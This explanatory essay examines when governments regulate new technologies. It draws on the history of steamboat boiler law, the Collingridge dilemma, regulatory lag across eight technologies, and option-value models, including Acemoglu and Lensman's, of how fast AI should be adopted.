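# When and how governments regulate a powerful new technology: timing, industry resistance and public demand, with AI as the current case

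## What safety regulation is and why its timing is hard

Safety regulation means binding public rules that aim to prevent harm from a technology. Such rules can govern how a manufacturer builds a product, who may operate it, what inspectors check, what the maker must tell the public, and who pays when someone gets hurt. Governments have applied them to steamboats, medicines, cars, aircraft and, in the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI), often long after the technology came into use. The delay is partly political, because firms resist and legislators have other business. But some delay would remain even if everyone wanted good rules, because governments tend to have the knowledge needed to write a rule and the power to enforce it at different times.

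### The forms a safety rule can take

The steam boiler is a useful example because nineteenth-century American law applied nearly every kind of safety rule to it. A boiler holds water and steam under pressure. If its plates are weak or the pressure gets too high, it bursts, and on a steamboat this happens within yards of the passengers.

A design standard prescribes the equipment or method a firm must use. In 1871, for example, the U.S. Congress required steamers carrying passengers or freight to have pipes and valves attached to the boiler so that the crew could send steam into the hold to put out a fire. A performance standard sets a goal, often a threshold, and leaves the method to the firm, as Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues explain in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*. A performance standard for a boiler might require it to hold one and a half times its working pressure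 without leaking, whatever metal the builder chose. Checking performance requires a test that people trust, whereas an official can check a pipe by looking at it.

A licence is permission to operate, which the state can withhold. An 1852 Act of the U.S. Congress barred officials from issuing papers to any passenger steamer that had not met the Act's safety provisions. Engineers also needed personal certificates, graded by class and valid for one year, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*.

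Inspection and disclosure requirements came earlier, in an Act that the U.S. Congress passed in 1838. Steamboat owners had to have the boiler inspected at least every six months and the hull at least every twelve. They also had to pay each inspector five dollars, give one copy of the certificate to the port official, and post another in a conspicuous part of the boat for passengers to read.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm. The 1838 Act helped victims by presuming negligence when escaping steam injured someone, so the owner had to disprove it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Steamboat New World v. King*. Courts also took inspections into account when deciding liability. In *Swarthout v. New Jersey Steamboat Co*, a New York court held that an inspector's certificate was not conclusive proof that a boiler was safe, so an owner who had passed inspection could still lose in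 court. In *Posey v. Scoville and others* (1881), the operators of the steamboat *Bonnie Lee* had replaced a burnt sheet in its boiler and never had the boiler retested as new. A federal court in Louisiana treated the missed test as negligence in itself.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese sorts these forms by whether a rule dictates means or ends, and whether it targets one cause of harm or the whole problem. A rule that requires a particular valve dictates a means and targets one cause. Liability sets the broadest end, since it amounts to a requirement not to hurt people, with no instructions on how to comply. A management-based rule falls between the two and requires a firm to plan for its own risks and follow the plan.

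### Rules before the harm and rules after it

Design standards, licences and pre-sale tests are before-the-fact rules, which a firm must meet before anyone buys or uses the product. Liability and penalties are after-the-fact rules, which take effect once harm has occurred. The two types of rule depend on different kinds of knowledge.

To write a rule before harm occurs, an official has to know what might go wrong and what would prevent it. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, describe two approaches. In risk analysis, regulators use existing data to estimate the likelihood and size of the harm, then look for ways to reduce it to an acceptable level. The estimates can be only as good as the data. For dioxins and furans, two families of toxic chemicals, different assumptions applied to the same experiments can yield risk estimates that differ by a factor of 1,600. Under precaution,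 regulators hold a product back until someone has shown it to be safe. This requires less knowledge of the harm, but it usually leaves out what people lose by going without the product.

A court hearing a damages claim doesn't have to forecast harm. But it needs a victim who can prove what caused the injury, a defendant who still exists and can pay, and a lawsuit filed in time. After a boiler explosion, victims can usually at least prove the cause. Marchant and Stevens in effect contrast this with carbon nanotubes, microscopic tubes that might damage the lungs if inhaled. Many firms make or use them, and nobody had studied their effects on human populations when the article appeared. The illness might also take decades to show, by which time the responsible firm may have closed.

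The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, reduced the choice between the two approaches to four factors: whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Some invented numbers show why the ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit matter so much. Suppose an explosion would do $1 million of damage, the boat's owner has $100,000 in total, and victims sue successfully half the time. A better valve cuts the yearly chance of an explosion by one percentage point:

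- Expected harm avoided: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 a year.
- Expected saving to the owner: 0.01 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $500 a year.

If the valve costs $2,000 a year, it is well worth having, but an owner who considers only damages payments will not buy it. A regulator could require the valve, but would first have to know that it was worth the cost. Shavell therefore concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) that using liability and regulation together is generally best.

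A committee of the U.S. Congress heard this argument from steamboat owners' defenders when it considered whether to amend the steamboat law. They said owners would not neglect safety, because accidents hurt their own interests, and engineers had their own lives at stake. The committee replied that most boats belonged to groups of investors who did business through agents, which meant that the people with money in a boat were often not the ones tending its boiler.

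### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the timing problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He started from two conditions, which Croy (1996) sets out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it. The trouble is that the two conditions seldom hold at once. Put as an argument:

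1. While a technology is young and easy to change, people do not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it.
2. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".
3. Therefore, controlling a technology is difficult whenever one attempts it.

Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed its design or use fairly easily, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in the petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but by then the car was hard to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies are developed around the first one, so changing it means changing them too.

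Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he tried to resolve the dilemma through its second premise. He argued that societies should prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes are quick to spot and easy to undo. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that his remedies went well beyond watching for errors. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, for instance by building many small plants instead of a few huge ones. Economists would say that this flexibility has option value, which is the value of being able to delay a choice until more is known.

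Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that someone has to decide how much to spend on it. A person in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. The remedy therefore relies on some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. This objection seems right, so it matters a good deal whether the first premise is true.

### How well the premises hold

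Neither premise always holds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews several decades of cases and finds that more is often known about a new technology's hazards than Collingridge supposed. Some of those hazards are already familiar from older technologies. A newly designed engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists already know a lot about what combustion emits.

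Scientists have also warned of danger before any harm occurred. In the early 1970s, biologists learning to splice genes between organisms (recombinant DNA) paused some of their research while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, which may have been due to good management or to luck, according to the article.

The second premise also has exceptions. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and then made manufacturers clean them up. Chlorofluorocarbons were widely used in refrigerators and spray cans when Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Governments still brought them under control, though with more delay and conflict than for familiar pollutants.

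Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest instance of the dilemma, but it is the most awkward case for him. Engineers could not fully calculate its accident risks, but regulators could insist on many layers of backup because there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. The article cites about 4,000 projected cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, against an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone. It concedes that a few decades may be too short a record for judging very rare disasters. Several countries have also not yet solved the storage of nuclear waste.

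So the dilemma is better read as a tendency than as a law. The article's most useful finding is that a newly discovered *mechanism* of harm predicts delay and conflict better than a new technology does. Croy makes the related point that foresight comes in degrees. Someone assessing the electric car in 1990 could predict far more than someone assessing the petrol car in 1908. However, letting a technology spread and cleaning up afterwards works only if the damage is repairable, and some harms are irreversible.

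### How the pacing problem differs

The pacing problem is about speed, whereas Collingridge's dilemma is about knowledge and entrenchment, but writers often merge the two. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, presents pacing as another description of the timing issue in Collingridge's dilemma. Gary Marchant, the law professor most closely associated with the term, defined the pacing problem more narrowly for ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

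Slowness and ignorance can each occur without the other. Marchant gives an example of slowness alone in his chapter of a 2011 book that Askland introduces. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon came to suspect that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to allow it, and Congress did not update the law until 1996. Ignorance cannot explain the delay, because experts knew that the clause was out of date. The early car is an example of ignorance without slowness. Cars spread over decades, which gave legislatures time to keep up, but they still could not regulate smog that nobody had foreseen.

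Marchant divides the pacing problem into laws written for a static world and institutions that are getting slower. His example of the first is the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, in which Congress tied states' clean-up duties to an ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and revision followed. He blames the institutional slowdown on legislative gridlock and the growing amount of analysis that agencies must complete before issuing a rule.

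These two problems need different remedies. Faster rulemaking helps when rules lag behind a technology, but not when regulators don't yet understand it, and it may even produce bad rules sooner. Marchant himself thought in 2011 that regulating nanotechnology would be premature, because nobody could yet predict where it was heading or even define it properly.

### Four features of emerging technologies, and why AI is a hard case

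A more recent account brings both problems into one list. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University that builds on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's work, identifies four features that make new technologies hard to regulate:

- **Little information at the start.** This is Collingridge's first premise, in milder form.
- **Continuing change.** A rule that fits today's version may not fit the next one, which is where pacing comes in. For both this and the lack of information, the paper recommends adaptive regulation, meaning rules with scheduled review and revision.
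- **Extreme outcomes.** Some technologies carry a small chance of enormous harm or enormous benefit. Periodic review is a poor safeguard against a disaster that happens before the first review, so the paper asks regulators to specify the extreme cases in advance and plan for them through scenarios.
- **Reactions to the rules themselves.** Firms and users may evade a rule or turn against it. Researchers easily sidestepped clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes. The paper's advice is to prepare for coping with harm as well as preventing it.

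AI scores badly on all four. It is general-purpose. One model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so a rule aimed at "AI" easily catches too much or too little. Developers release new versions within months, while a statute can take years. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* (2026), adds that the systems' workings are opaque and that rivalry between states distorts how governments judge the risks. Perhaps the most important difficulty is that the firms building a model usually understand it best. The early ignorance Collingridge described may then be the regulator's alone, and a regulator that relies on the industry for its facts is more exposed to regulatory capture, in which the rules come to serve the firms. Shavell's factors conflict here. The firms' better knowledge favours liability, but a harm too large for any firm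 to pay for favours rules set beforehand. In 2017 Marchant and Stevens favoured responding after the fact. They recommended monitoring and "kill switches" for AI because its gravest risks seemed "diffuse and distant", so their advice depended on that estimate being right.

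## How long past technologies went without safety rules

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's practical introduction and its safety rules. Its length depends on which rules one counts, because the first binding law is often weak and the first effective one may come decades later. American steamboats ran for 31 years before Congress passed a safety law, and for 45 or 64 years before it passed an effective one, depending on how one judges the later Acts.

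### Eight technologies on one scale

Each period in the table starts with the first regular service or public sale, because inventions can remain curiosities for years before that. An effective regime here means specific safety requirements and a body able to enforce them throughout its territory. Applying that test takes judgement, and a historian of any one of these technologies might well choose a different year.

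The steamboat dates and the 1906 drug law come from *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*. The period for AI starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) treats as the moment officials began to worry about generative AI. For the other dates, the table names the event or statute used. It dates laws by the year they passed, except for the EU's AI Act, which it dates by when the act entered into force.

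| Technology | Practical use | First binding safety law | First effective regime | Lag to each, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats (US) | 1807, Fulton's *Clermont* | 1838, Steamboat Act | 1852 or 1871, later Steamboat Acts | 31; 45 or 64 |
| Railways (Britain) | 1830, Liverpool and Manchester Railway | 1840, Railway Regulation Act | 1889, Regulation of Railways Act | 10; 59 |
| Electricity (New York) | 1882, Edison's Pearl Street station | 1884, state law ordering city wires underground | 1889, when the city began cutting down overhead wires | 2; 7 |
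| Cars (US) | 1896, Duryea's first production cars | 1901, Connecticut's speed limits | 1966, federal car safety law | 5; 70 |
| Aircraft (US) | 1914, first scheduled airline | 1926, Air Commerce Act | 1926, same Act | 12; 12 |
| Medicines (US) | 1899, Bayer's aspirin | 1906, Pure Food and Drug Act | 1938, federal drug law | 7; 39 |
| Nuclear power (US) | 1957, Shippingport plant | 1954, Atomic Energy Act | 1954, same Act | −3; −3 |
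| AI (EU) | November 2022, ChatGPT | August 2024, AI Act | Too early to judge | 1.7; unknown |

Across the eight cases, the median lag was about six years to the first binding law and 39 years to an effective regime. The cases were hand-picked and are too few to give a reliable average, but in most of them the legislature passed a law within about a decade, and most of the delay came afterwards.

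Early safety laws tended to leave out the hardest requirements. Britain's 1840 Act made railway companies report serious accidents and let government inspectors examine their lines, but until 1889 the government could not compel companies to use block signalling, which keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. Connecticut's law limited how fast people drove but did not regulate how cars were built. The 1906 drug law, according to *Boiler Wrecks*, did not require sellers to show that a medicine was safe, so officials had to find dangerous products already on the market. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the law did not forbid false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress did not require evidence of safety before sale until 1938.

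### Three steamboat laws and the wrecks before them

Congress considered bills on boiler safety in 1824 and 1832, but both failed, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). After the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded in 1830, killing about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers ran experiments between 1831 and 1836, including some in which they blew up boilers in a quarry. Among other things, they disproved a popular theory that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded.

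On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded just after it cast off near Cincinnati. Nobody knows exactly how many people were aboard. Langlois and colleagues put the dead at 151, while Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* gives more than 300 passengers and 117 survivors, which implies over 180 deaths. The Senate had already passed a safety bill that year. The explosion prompted the House to act, and the bill became law 73 days later.

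In 1838 the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required regular inspections but set no standard for them. Inspectors only had to give their opinion on whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use". Federal district judges, who knew no more about boilers than legislators did, chose the inspectors. The Act also barred anyone with a financial interest in making engines or boilers from serving as an inspector, which was sensible but ruled out many of the people who understood them. An inspector's only income was the fee the owner paid. Langlois and colleagues describe the resulting inspections as often perfunctory when not fraudulent. Even a careful inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure.

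One specific provision shows how poorly Congress still understood the problem. It required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the steam pressure down. Most explosions happened at or near docks, but a major reason was that the pumps feeding water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. Opening the valve didn't replace the water, so the level still fell, and the fire overheated the exposed metal and weakened the boiler.

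Congress passed the next law 33 days after the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson River on July 28, 1852, while racing a rival boat for business. According to *Boiler Wrecks*, the boat had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 passengers died. Congress was also responding to earlier boiler explosions, which explain the law's detailed boiler rules much better than the fire does. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law passed.

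The main new rule was a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure above what it would face in service. The U.S. Congress wrote the pressure limits into the statute. A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron plate, could run at no more than 110 pounds per square inch and had to withstand one and a half times that, 165, in the test. Manufacturers had to stamp their plates with the quality of the iron, and inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. Pilots and engineers needed licences. The government took over paying the inspectors, which western boat owners had wanted.

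Enforcement remained largely local. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw district boards and met once a year to agree on rules, but no single official ran the system. Within months, Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* criticized New York inspectors for not holding owners strictly to the new requirements.

The steamboat *Sultana* exposed the weakness on a much larger scale when it exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis on April 27, 1865. Most of those aboard were Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Voulgaris (2026), in *Written in Blood*, a history of the Coast Guard's safety work, reports that the boat was carrying more than 2,400 people and had a legal capacity of 376. An estimated 1,700 to 1,800 people died. The man who repaired its damaged boiler at Vicksburg testified that the captain was in too much of a hurry for the full repair.

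Better standards would have done little for the *Sultana*'s passengers, because the people at the scene ignored the rules that already existed. The 1852 Act provided for passenger limits on longer voyages, and owners who broke one could forfeit each extra passenger's fare plus ten dollars. The *Sultana* was the deadliest of the three wrecks, yet it brought the slowest reform. Congress at first only amended the old law, capping boiler pressure at 150 pounds and requiring more safety valves. The full overhaul came in February 1871, almost six years after the explosion.

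In 1871 the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, which put a supervising inspector-general in charge of the whole inspection service. A board of inspectors met every year in Washington, and its rules had "the force of law" once the Treasury Secretary approved them, so Congress could leave technical updates to people who knew boilers. Local inspectors who lacked the required qualifications lost their posts. Captains and mates needed licences too, and the law covered nearly all commercial steamers, including those that carried only freight.

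### Which Act ended the wait?

*Boiler Wrecks* treats the 1871 Act as the real solution because it supplied the central oversight that the earlier Acts lacked. The law professor Pierce (2017) rates the 1852 system much more highly, crediting its Board of Supervising Inspectors with saving thousands of lives by issuing scores of rules within a few years.

Early reports favoured the 1852 Act. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* reported that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the law's first seven months, against about 500 deaths in the same months of 1852. That comparison makes the Act look too effective, because it sets a terrible year against a good one, and some of the improvement did not last. Estimates in Langlois and colleagues imply about 238 deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers in 1852, 10 in 1853 and 114 in 1854. The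 letter's higher figure for 1852 may include deaths from fires and collisions.

Langlois and colleagues therefore looked at the whole period from 1825 to 1860. They counted explosions and deaths per person-mile, meaning one person carried one mile, so that growing traffic would not distort the comparison. They then estimated how far the rate departed from its long-run trend after each Act, allowing for the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect. The 1852 Act had a large one:

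- The estimated effect on the logarithm of the explosion rate was −1.049.
- Since e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35, boats had about 65% fewer explosions per person-mile than the trend alone would predict.

Tests using false dates for the law support the result. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dated the law to 1848 or 1850. It was weaker but still present when they used 1854 and 1856, as one would expect if a lasting change had begun shortly before those years.

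However, boats had been getting safer long before Congress passed an effective law. Engineers were adopting better water gauges, stronger boiler ends and the "doctor pump", which kept supplying the boiler with water while the boat stood still. Langlois and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the law by projecting the pre-1852 trend forward. In 1853 the actual explosion rate was 77% below that projection. By 1860 it was only 42% below, because the projection kept falling. The Act seems to have brought forward by many years an improvement that was already under way.

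The evidence for 1871 is weaker. MarineLink's *US Coast Guard Travelling Inspectors' Centenary* reports that deaths on the waterways fell from 700 to 241 under the new leadership, but gives no years for either figure. Central inspection also failed in 1904, when the excursion steamer *General Slocum* caught fire in New York a month after passing inspection and more than 1,000 people died. President Theodore Roosevelt fired the officials involved, and further safety requirements followed.

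The lag before safety rules can differ for each kind of harm a technology causes. For boiler explosions, the most defensible figure is 45 years. For overcrowding and uneven enforcement, it is at least 64 years, and arguably 97 if the inspection service became reliable only after the *General Slocum* disaster.

### Years are a poor measure of exposure

Measuring the lag in years also leaves out the number of people at risk, which may grow enormously during that time. By Langlois and colleagues' estimates, which begin in 1825, passengers travelled about 1.8 billion miles by steamboat on the western rivers through the end of 1837. They travelled about 10.4 billion miles between 1838 and the end of 1851, while the weak first law was in force.

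The 14 years after the first Act involved more than five times as much travel as the 13 years before it. Travel also became safer per mile, so deaths did not rise in proportion. Still, treating the problem as solved in 1838 would leave out most of the exposure to the danger. When a technology spreads quickly, passing a weak law and then waiting years to strengthen it may do more damage than starting late.

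### Where AI falls on the scale

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The EU's AI Act entered into force 20 months later, on August 1, 2024. California's governor signed the state's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, on September 29, 2025, two years and ten months after ChatGPT's release. Both lags are short compared with those for steamboats or railways, and close to the two years New York took to set safety rules for electricity.

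Other starting dates give very different answers. The clock to the AI Act could also start in:

- **2020**, when OpenAI opened access to its earlier language model GPT-3: about four years.
- **2012**, when a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the modern boom: about 12 years.
- **1956**, when researchers met at Dartmouth College to found the field: 68 years.

The starting date for steamboats is also debatable. John Fitch ran a regular passenger service in 1790, at half the price of a stagecoach, but could not make it profitable. Counting from Fitch instead of Fulton raises the lag to the first federal law from 31 years to 48. Fulton is the better starting point for measuring how long the public used steamboats at scale without protection, and by the same reasoning ChatGPT is a fair starting point for general-purpose chatbots.

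ChatGPT's release is a poor starting point for AI as a whole. Banks and employers were using software to score borrowers and sort job applicants well before 2022, and the AI Act covers many such systems. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, as a law for these older uses of AI. The 20-month figure therefore makes the EU look quicker than it was.

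The end of the lag is also hard to date, because a law's requirements can take effect months after the law itself. The AI Act's first prohibitions applied from February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. The U.S. Congress passed the steamboat Act in August 1852 but delayed most of its duties until January 1853 on the western rivers and March elsewhere. The length of the lag also depends on which government is counted. Connecticut began licensing pilots in 1911, 15 years before the federal Air Commerce Act. China's rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's Act entered into force.

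### Do governments always regulate late?

Many people draw a general rule from histories like these. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* describes a pattern in which innovators make the rules until those rules start to harm the public interest, and then government steps in. The steamboat fits this well, but there are several problems with calling the pattern a law of history.

Bartrip's *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) cites a complaint that historians study successful reforms and neglect the failures, then examines one of the failures. Steam boilers on land in mid-nineteenth-century Britain killed many people and prompted official inquiries and frequent demands for action, but the state never set up a system of regular inspection. A table of regulatory lags leaves out such cases because no law marks the end of the wait, so it makes governments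 look quicker than they were.

Some technologies had safety rules from the start, and overlooking them makes regulation seem slower than it has been. American nuclear power is the clearest example. Congress provided for reactor licences in 1954, three years before the Shippingport plant supplied electricity to the public. The quality of that early regime is open to dispute, since the same agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s, but it was not late. Britain passed its Electric Lighting Act, which allowed officials to attach safety conditions to electricity supply, in 1882, the year Edison's first public stations opened in London and New York. Britain's Red Flag Acts, written for heavy steam vehicles, were already in force when the petrol car arrived.

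In each of these exceptions, officials had legal authority over the technology before it spread. The state already controlled nuclear technology because of the bomb. The British government was used to giving private companies permission to dig up streets, and it already had road laws that covered cars. When steamboats arrived, by contrast, the United States had no federal safety regulation, and Congress spent years arguing about whether it should interfere with private property by setting safety rules. Existing authority may explain much of the difference in timing, though a handful of cases cannot prove it.

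Calling a rule "late" also implies that the government could usefully have acted sooner. For steamboats, it might be fairer to measure the delay from when someone knew what to require. The Franklin Institute finished its experiments in 1836, and its recommendations covered fusible alloys, which melt and release steam when a boiler gets too hot, among other things. The U.S. Congress made these alloys compulsory in 1852, so the avoidable delay on that measure was about 16 years rather than 45. Part of the delay arose because the findings spread slowly. The Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one, and Congress passed its first effective boiler law three years later.

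## The case for waiting and the case for acting first

Whether Congress should have regulated steamboats sooner depends on what it could have learned by waiting and how much harm the delay caused. Economists have studied such questions since the 1970s, first for land and pollution and lately for AI. They can't use their models to calculate when to regulate AI, because nobody knows the numbers to put in, but the models do show which facts matter. The most important is whether allowing something harmful would be harder to undo than restricting something good.

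### What waiting is worth

The idea of option value in environmental economics goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a version in which society must decide in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent. Nobody knows at first how much the land will be worth in its natural state, but everyone finds out before the second decision.

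The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would bring $10 million of benefits in the first period. In the second it will bring either $60 million of benefits or $40 million of harm, with equal chances. Once people start using it, nobody can withdraw it. The expected values are:

- **Allow it now:** 10 + (0.5 × 60) − (0.5 × 40) = $20 million.
- **Wait, but learn nothing:** (0.5 × 60) − (0.5 × 40) = $10 million.
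- **Wait, learn, and allow it only if it is safe:** (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 0) = $30 million.

An analyst who ignored learning would allow the technology now, because that is worth $20 million and waiting is worth only $10 million. Counting learning raises the value of waiting to $30 million, which makes it the better choice. The OECD and many economists call this $20 million increase quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step.

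Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar measure for firms deciding when to build a factory. Fisher argued that the two measures were formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that they differ. The earlier measure is the value of learning if you wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting. In the example, learning is worth $20 million, but waiting beats allowing the technology now by only $10 million, because the delay gives up the first period's benefits.

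Uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait. If the government could withdraw the technology at no cost, it could allow it now, collect the first $10 million, and still avoid the harm later. Allowing it now would then be worth $40 million, more than any other choice.

### Rules can be hard to undo too

Allowing a technology can be irreversible, but so can a safety rule, if firms must scrap machines or buy equipment that has no other use. Option value therefore supports both sides, because a government that restricts a technology now can still allow it later, while one that waits can still decide never to regulate it. In *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, Pommeret and Prieur describe these two effects as opposing.

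*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which small changes reverse the choice between acting now and waiting. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and ending the emissions would cost an unrecoverable $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, that figure will become either $10 or $30, with equal probability.

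An ordinary cost-benefit test favours acting at once, because the avoided damage is worth $2.5 billion. However, waiting ten years and acting only if the damage turns out to be high is better by $87 million, since there is an even chance of never having to spend the $2 billion. Pindyck then changes one assumption at a time:

- **The pollution lasts longer.** If it breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $162 million.
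- **The policy is easier to reverse.** If repeal would recover 90% of the cost, acting now is better by $98 million.
- **The damage is more uncertain.** If the later figure will be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, waiting is better by $506 million.

The last result is surprising because people often treat greater uncertainty as a reason for caution. Pindyck's explanation is that waiting can spare society an expensive policy against a harm that turns out to be small. The smaller the harm could turn out to be, the more society would regret having acted too soon. But in this example damage is proportional to the amount of pollution, with no tipping point. If ten more years of emissions could destroy an ecosystem, the worst case would matter much more.

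For option value, a decision is irreversible if it rules out a choice people may want later. The word also has a broader meaning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. If officials delay a good medicine by a year, some patients lose a year of treatment forever, which is a real harm, but the officials can still approve the medicine. If the delay drives the only manufacturer out of business, they may lose that option.

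### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, turned this reasoning into a model of how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI. It has five parts:

1. **Two technologies.** Each sector of the economy uses an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one, whose quality grows faster.
2. **An unknown chance of disaster.** The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. Society starts with some belief, μ, about how likely this is. If the danger is real, the disaster arrives at a random time, at a rate of λ per year.
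3. **Learning.** Each year without a disaster makes the danger less likely to be real. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ).
4. **Irreversibility.** If disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back. As a possible case, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students.
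5. **Damage that grows with capability.** A stuck sector suffers damage of δ times the new technology's quality, because a more capable tool does more harm when misused. Some sectors have a higher δ than others.

A planner who cares about the whole of society lets a sector switch if the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. The following numbers are purely illustrative:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
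|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | r | 5% |
| Growth of the old technology | g | 1% |
| Growth of the new technology | G | 3% |
| Disaster arrival rate, if the danger is real | λ | 0.1 a year |
| Chance that a sector cannot switch back | η | 0.5 |
| Comparative advantage of the new technology | α | 1 |
| Quality of the new technology relative to the old | R | 1.2 |
| Damage in different sectors | δ | spread evenly from 1 to 3 |

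If a sector's old technology produces 1 unit a year and the new one produces 1.2, switching gains 0.2 units a year. If society puts the chance of a real danger at 10%, the yearly risk that disaster strikes and the sector is stuck is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005.

A stuck sector loses the old technology's output forever, which has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.01) = 25. It also suffers any damage that exceeds the new technology's output, worth (δ − 1) × 1.2 ÷ (0.05 − 0.03), or 60 × (δ − 1). A sector with δ = 1.1 has an expected yearly loss of 0.005 × (25 + 6) = 0.155, which is less than 0.2, so it should switch. A sector with δ = 2 has an expected yearly loss of 0.005 × (25 + 60) = 0.425, which is more than 0.2, so it should wait.

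The break-even point is δ = 1.25. Acemoglu and Lensman call this the damage threshold, L, and give a general formula for it in their equation (8). In the symbols above:

(L − α) ÷ (r − G) = (α − 1/R) ÷ (μλη) − (1/R) ÷ (r − g)

Sectors with damage below L adopt the technology, and the rest wait. Since damage is spread evenly from 1 to 3 across sectors, the share that adopts is (L − 1) ÷ 2, or zero if L is below 1.

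| Belief that the danger is real | Growth of the new technology | Damage threshold | Share of sectors that should adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 0.92 | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 3% | 1.92 | about 46% |
| 10% | 4% | 1.125 | 6.25% |

At this rate of learning, the belief falls from 20% to 10% after about eight disaster-free years, and to 5% after another seven to eight. The table holds the quality ratio at 1.2 to isolate the effect of the belief. In the full model, the ratio also grows, which further encourages adoption.

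The model's most surprising result, in the last row, is that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, mainly because damage grows along with capability. Each unit of damage beyond the sector's output causes a loss of 60 in present value at 3% growth and 120 at 4%, so the planner can tolerate only half as much of it at the higher rate. Delay also matters less when growth is faster, because more of the technology's benefits lie far in the future, where a late start barely reduces them.

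Faster growth also widens the quality gap between the two technologies, which can briefly outweigh the extra caution. More importantly, the result depends on damage exceeding everything the sector produces with the new technology. When damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption. People who disagree about whether rapid AI progress is a reason to slow down may be disagreeing about how bad the worst outcomes are.

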